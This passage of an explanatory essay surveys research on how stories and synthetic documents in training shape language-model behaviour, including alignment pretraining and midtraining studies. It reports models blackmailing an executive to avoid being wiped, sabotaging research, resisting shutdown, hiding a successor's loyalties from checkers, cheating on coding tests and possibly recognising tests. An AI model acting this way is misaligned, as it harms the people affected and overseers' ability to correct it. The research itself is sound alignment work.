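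MACHIAVELLI, which Alexander Pan and colleagues published in 2023, extended this kind of test to 134 adventure games in which the player picks from written options. Language models labelled the roughly half a million scenes for harm, breaches of ethics and attempts to gain power. The researchers found some tension between earning points and behaving well, and reduced it by using language models to steer the agents.

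The agents in the Jiminy Cricket tests relied on models such as GPT-2, released in 2019, which are tiny by present standards. Their scores are evidence about the methods, but little evidence of how a current language model would behave in the same games.

### Naming the principle

The 2025 work on Goofus and Gallant tried to supply the reasons that Delphi lacks. Al Nahian and colleagues drew 27 principles, such as being responsible, from an existing classification of human values. They asked 150 workers to choose the principles that each captioned picture upheld or violated. The workers agreed only moderately, often because several principles fitted the same action. For example, a boy who studies before watching television is being responsible but also doing as he is told.

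The researchers then gave GPT-4o the caption and a written description of the picture, told it whether the boy had followed or broken a norm, and had it name the two most fitting principles. In a check of 100 examples, reviewers accepted at least one of the two principles in 93% of cases and both in 61%. Accepting a suggestion is easier than arriving at the same one independently, and GPT-4o did not have to decide whether the boy was behaving well.

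A smaller model trained on GPT-4o's answers matched GPT-4o on the main principle for 52.9% of new examples, and on one of the two principles for 74.8%. People had reviewed GPT-4o's answers for only 150 of the 819 pictures.

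## Stories as training text for language models

Quixote turned stories into points, and the classifier trained on *Goofus & Gallant* needed labels that showed which boy was behaving badly. A language model can learn about conduct from stories without either, because it learns to continue them. To continue a story well, it has to predict that a miser will send a beggar away and that a saint will not. The model learns how characters of many kinds behave, but nothing in this training marks one of them as the one to copy.

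Developers first *pretrain* a language model on a huge collection of text. This produces a *base model* that can continue many kinds of writing. In *post-training*, they train it further on sample conversations and people's preferences so that it answers as a helpful assistant. On one account, post-training mostly selects a character that the base model can already play. The sample conversations cover only some situations, and in others the model would fall back on its training text about similar characters. For an AI assistant, that text includes a lot of science fiction.

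### Tales of treacherous machines

In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the ship's computer HAL 9000 kills most of the crew. A model that has learned from stories like this how an AI behaves might behave that way itself when developers tell it that it is an AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) calls this danger self-fulfilling misalignment, a term from an essay by Alex Turner, and counts behavior such as deceiving people, seeking power or resisting shutdown as misaligned. *Hyperstition studies*, a page in an online review of AI safety research, describes a loop in which people write stories about AI, the stories become training data, and the data shape what later AI systems do.

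Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, thinks this has already happened. In 2025 it reported that models from several developers sometimes did seriously wrong things in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model handling a company's email reads that an executive is about to have the model wiped and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 was among the models that resorted to blackmail.

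Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, blame a gap in Claude's safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chat and did not cover an AI working by itself with tools. They think Claude treated the email scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AIs do in such stories. To test this, they changed the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved badly as Claude and much worse under other names.

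The result fits the idea that the model plays characters. It is weaker evidence that science fiction is to blame, though the researchers say that is most likely where the model learned what to expect of AIs. Safety training had linked good conduct to the name Claude, so a new name would weaken that link wherever the bad conduct came from. The researchers do not report training a Claude without science fiction for comparison. Anthropic was less cautious in public, attributing the blackmail primarily to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026).

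### Four models that read different things about AI

Tice and colleagues trained models with and without text about AI. Their four models were small, with 6.9 billion parameters each, and learned from about 550 billion tokens. The baseline model read ordinary web text. For the filtered model, the researchers removed documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent non-human beings negatively, about 9% of the main collection, and replaced them with other documents. The last two models read the same text as the baseline plus extra documents about AI, which made up about 1% of the total. The AIs behaved badly in one model's extra documents and well in the other's.

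Language models wrote these extra documents as news articles, research papers, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film plots. Each described an AI in a high-stakes situation and explained why it took one course of action and avoided the other.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad option. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' specification, or make it loyal to the model's own values and hide this from the people who check. The researchers had produced thousands of documents about the scenario in each of 2,671 questions. They produced none for the other 1,503, which came from textbooks, to see whether any effect would carry over to them.

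The table shows the percentage of questions on which the model chose the bad option. For the last column, the researchers also told the model that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| What the model read about AI | Base model, questions with matching documents | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, questions with matching documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 | 34 |
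| Almost nothing | 31 | 22 | 28 |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51 | 40 | 21 |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9 | 6 | 9 |

Removing text about AI led the base model to make better choices, so what people ordinarily write about AI seems to do some harm. But the filter removed technical and news articles as well as fiction, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of stories. Adding good examples improved the model's choices far more than filtering did.

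The third row doesn't fit the simple version of the worry. Extra documents about treacherous AIs made the base model slightly worse on the matching questions and no worse on the others, but after post-training that model was better than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many examples of bad conduct may be easier to train to avoid it. Yet when they added such documents only near the end of the base model's training, the post-trained model chose the bad option 42% to 43% of the time, compared with 34% for the baseline. They have no clear explanation for why the timing matters so much.

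Timing mattered less for the good documents. Adding half a billion tokens of them in the last 1% of training worked nearly as well as spreading ten times as many throughout. Without the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates after post-training were 15% and 13%, against 35% for the baseline. With the good documents, average scores on seven standard tests of ability fell from 49% to between 45% and 47%, though some of the drop may be due to chance. The researchers trained each kind of model only once, at about $35,000 a time.

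### Novels with a kinder machine

Aaron Silverbook's *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice* proposed writing positive stories about AI to counter any harm that dark ones do to AI models, and put the cost at about $5,000. Silverbook's *Silicon Morality Plays* announced the resulting five thousand AI-generated novels, which retell well-known plots with a helpful AI added. In the retelling of *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, for example, Huck has an AI companion who doesn't turn evil.

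He and his colleagues then tried to get around the existing stories about AI by generating forty thousand new ones, each about ten thousand words long. The stories feature a kind of angelic being, named only by a made-up symbol, that is always good to humans. The beings are advisers, village elders or members of a household, in settings from ancient Egypt to the Great Depression. Because the symbol was new, no one had written a story in which such a being turned on humanity. Developers could then tell a model that it was one of these beings.

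Each story illustrates three principles from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. Silverbook's *Special Persona Training* reports that some principles were difficult to write stories about. The obvious antagonist for a story against racism is a very racist man, and the models were reluctant to write him. Storytellers usually show a norm by having somebody break it, which is difficult for an author who wants to keep bad conduct out of the text.

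Tice and colleagues tested both collections by adding them late in the training of filtered models. Neither was nearly as effective as the scenario documents. When told that it was one of the angelic beings, the model trained on the stories about them chose the bad option less often than the ordinary baseline. But the filter alone had lowered the rate from 45% to 31%, so the stories may not account for all of the improvement.

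Tice and colleagues offer several explanations for the poor results. A novel spends most of its words on scenery, plot and other characters, so any given stretch contains little about the AI. The small models may not have been able to generalize from kindness on a raft to honesty about a successor. The scenario documents also had an unfair advantage because the researchers generated them from the situations in the test. They say a proper comparison would need stories and documents made from the same source, which they did not have.

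Silverbook was more pessimistic about fiction. He thought his stories were too repetitive for people to enjoy but "not nearly repetitive enough" for training a model. Blunt, repeated statements that the beings were always good seemed to him to work better. He also doubted that developers should tell a model in real use that it is an angel, since it isn't one.

### Stories written from Claude's constitution

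Anthropic had better results with fiction. In their first experiment, Kutasov and colleagues gave a base model the constitution and had it write stories about superintelligent AIs that live by it. None of the stories was about blackmail or resembled the tests. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories, then on general chat, and compared it with one trained only on the chat. The model trained on stories misbehaved significantly less often in the dilemmas.

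They then generated a much larger and more varied set of documents, totaling over 300 million tokens. It included fiction as well as blog posts, podcast transcripts and papers about the constitution, some of them critical of it. The blackmail rate fell from over 60% to 25%. With a set that emphasized positive stories more, it fell from 65% to 19%.

Another 12,000 or so stories portray what the researchers call good mental health. The AI in these stories sets boundaries, copes with self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations, and the narrator describes what it is thinking and feeling. Many are just about an awkward exchange with a user. When the researchers added these stories to their other documents, misconduct fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. They are not sure why. The psychological themes may matter, or any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well.

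Anthropic's stories differ from Silverbook's in several ways that could explain Anthropic's better results. Anthropic's stories describe the AI's inner life, their main character is the kind of AI that the model will later play, and the researchers combined most of them with documents that state the same principles directly. Anthropic's models also presumably had far more than 6.9 billion parameters. No one has varied these factors one at a time. The evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the model and wrote the constitution, the stories and most of the tests.

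Riedl had hoped that machines would find in a culture's stories the values that nobody had managed to write down. Here the company writes the values down first, and a language model turns them into stories. The new stories are supposed to counteract the culture's existing stories about machines. They can convey only what somebody put into the constitution or what the model that wrote them already knew about good conduct.

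### Examples, reasons and principles

Fiction is one of several ways to show a model good conduct. Kutasov and colleagues compared some of the others, starting from Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved 22% of the time across three dilemmas (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime).

| Further training | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 transcripts in which an AI turns down a similar temptation | 15% |
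| Similar transcripts in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | about 3% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas themselves | about 1%, from a tenth of the text |

The small gain in the second row is surprising, because the transcripts closely resembled the test and the AI did the right thing in every one. In many of them it did its work and ignored the chance to cheat. To get the transcripts in the third row, the researchers told the model to think carefully about its role, be open about its uncertainty and leave final decisions to people, then deleted this instruction before training. Those replies therefore differed from the ones in the second row in attitude as well as in how much they explained.

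In the last row, the person faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. One user, a security architect for a power grid, asks how much automatic defences should be able to do without human approval. Claude refuses to pick a number, says who should be involved in the decision, and suggests speeding up the approvals. The quality of the answers accounted for most of the difference. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to better fit the constitution, misconduct was 19%.

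The advice is not fiction, but like the stories that Anthropic found useful, it explains why the character acts as it does. Scheherazade's plot graphs, by contrast, kept only the events.

Examples of behavior can fit many principles, and documents that explain the behavior can determine which one a model learns. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, fine-tuned two copies of a model on identical conversations in which an assistant prefers, for example, cream cheese to Brie. Before this, one copy had been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

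The same team then tried the method on dilemmas like Anthropic's, in which an AI learns that it may be replaced. Their documents explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and borrowed Buddhist ideas about impermanence. On Qwen2.5-32B, these documents and example conversations together cut misconduct from 68% to 5%, while example conversations with the assistant's reasoning but no documents cut it only to 48%. On the newer Qwen3-32B, misconduct fell from 54% to 7% with both and to 14% with the examples alone. With many more examples that included reasoning, the examples alone matched the combination on the newer model.

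Li, Wichers and colleagues also compared three versions of the principles, all built on the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another explained the reasons for them, and a third had many more detailed rules and was as long as the version with reasons. Both longer versions led to better conduct than the bare rules. The reasons were better than the extra rules at preventing one failure, in which the model twisted its own safety rules to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with the extra rules and 2% with the reasons.

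These results are reasonable evidence that models learn more from examples of behavior when the reasons for it are explained. They are less informative about stories, because the experiments used different models, tests and amounts of text, and none compared a good story with a good essay that made the same point.

### Does the good character turn up elsewhere?

A model might behave well in these tests because it recognises them. Thousands of documents about AIs that resist temptation also teach a model what a temptation set by researchers looks like. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) raises this possibility and leaves it to future work. Kutasov and colleagues address a narrower version, in which the model has already read about the test, by using models that finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. A model could still notice that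 the scenario is too neat to be real, since an AI facing shutdown happens to learn of an affair it can use for blackmail.

Tice and colleagues' test is especially open to this objection because it lists a good and a bad option side by side and the model only has to pick a letter. They chose this simple format because their models were too small to use tools or carry out long tasks.

The effect may also be limited to situations like those in the training text. On a personality questionnaire, Tice and colleagues' good documents lowered the base model's scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy but hardly changed its scores for ordinary traits such as agreeableness. Post-training then removed most of the differences.

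OpenAI tested the same idea on a larger model, similar in size to its o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs, another on 230,000 about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason through math and coding problems, leaving out any safety training that could have hidden the effect.

On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller than in the original study. In more realistic conversations, the copy trained on text about good AIs and the copy trained on text about bad AIs mostly behaved alike, and at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On one test of concern for people's long-term welfare, the copy trained on text about bad AIs did best. On tests that required carrying out tasks, such as coding problems that the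 model could pass only by cheating, the three did not differ significantly on average.

The documents about bad AIs did not make the model worse, which is the strongest evidence against the idea that a model simply copies the AIs it reads about. OpenAI's researchers suggest that both kinds of document may make the model more sensitive to questions of good and bad conduct, which later training can build on. They call their results preliminary and think other documents might work better.

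Anthropic's researchers found that training carried over more to new situations, though not with every method. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like those in the test and hardly ever blackmailed anyone. But in situations very different from those dilemmas, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them. The advice conversations and the stories were much less like the dilemmas, but training on them still improved behavior in the dilemmas, so Kutasov and colleagues trust these two methods more.

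### Does it last?

Post-training weakened the effect in Tice and colleagues' models but did not remove it. Their safety examples mostly concerned people asking for harmful help, not AIs deceiving people. The model pretrained on text about good AIs behaved slightly worse after post-training when it had no instruction to be harmless. In a summary of *Alignment Pretraining* on the Alignment Forum, they add that further harmless training on unrelated material moved models back towards their rates of misbehaviour before post-training. This helps models whose pretraining text was good and makes the others worse. Good pretraining text did not prevent *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad conduct, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in general.

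Kutasov and colleagues report that the benefits of their documents lasted and even grew during reinforcement learning. However, they used the part of their training that rewards harmlessness, which the documents also encourage. OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded correct mathematics and code, and the effect of the documents mostly disappeared.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when later training works against earlier training. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. One 190-million-token set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter that shares work fairly, for instance by favoring the crew with the fewest jobs that year. Another set described dispatchers who always take the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 decisions in which the fair crew was also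 the cheapest, so the models could not tell from the examples which motive was right.

In new cases where the motives conflicted, the model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones in which the dispatcher broke the charter to save money, the model followed the charter 13% of the time. In the reverse experiment, a model that had read about profit-seeking dispatchers chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, which fell to 46% when 2% of the examples favored the charter.

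This finding matters if it holds outside the invented world, because real training data contain many examples that reward getting a result over getting it properly. The researchers note that they used a simple setting, ran most experiments only once, and may have used weaker methods than large companies do.

Baines and colleagues also trained models on examples that covered five of the charter's seven clauses, leaving the other two covered only in the documents. Models learned the five clauses perfectly, whether or not they had read the documents. On the other two, reading the documents raised the share of correct decisions from 19% to 53% in the larger model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of those two clauses with general descriptions of crews and dispatchers who respected them. Stories that leave a norm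 unstated would give a model even less information about it.

Reinforcement learning weakened the charter's effect further. Reading the documents made one model 34 percentage points more likely to follow the charter with ordinary fine-tuning, but only 8 points more likely with reinforcement learning, where it mostly chose the cheapest crew. When the researchers let it reason before answering, it often considered the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, but still chose the cheapest crew.

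Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues report in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026) that OpenAI got broad and lasting improvements by directly rewarding good conduct in realistic scenarios, without stories. Somebody has to judge conduct in those scenarios, as Quixote's designers had to do when they set its rewards.

A language model can therefore know a character without playing it. In Baines and colleagues' experiment, the model that had switched to the cheapest crews still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as readily as the one that followed it. Kutasov and colleagues found a related gap in Claude. After they trained it on documents about its constitution, it answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and Claude Opus 4.5 still did so.
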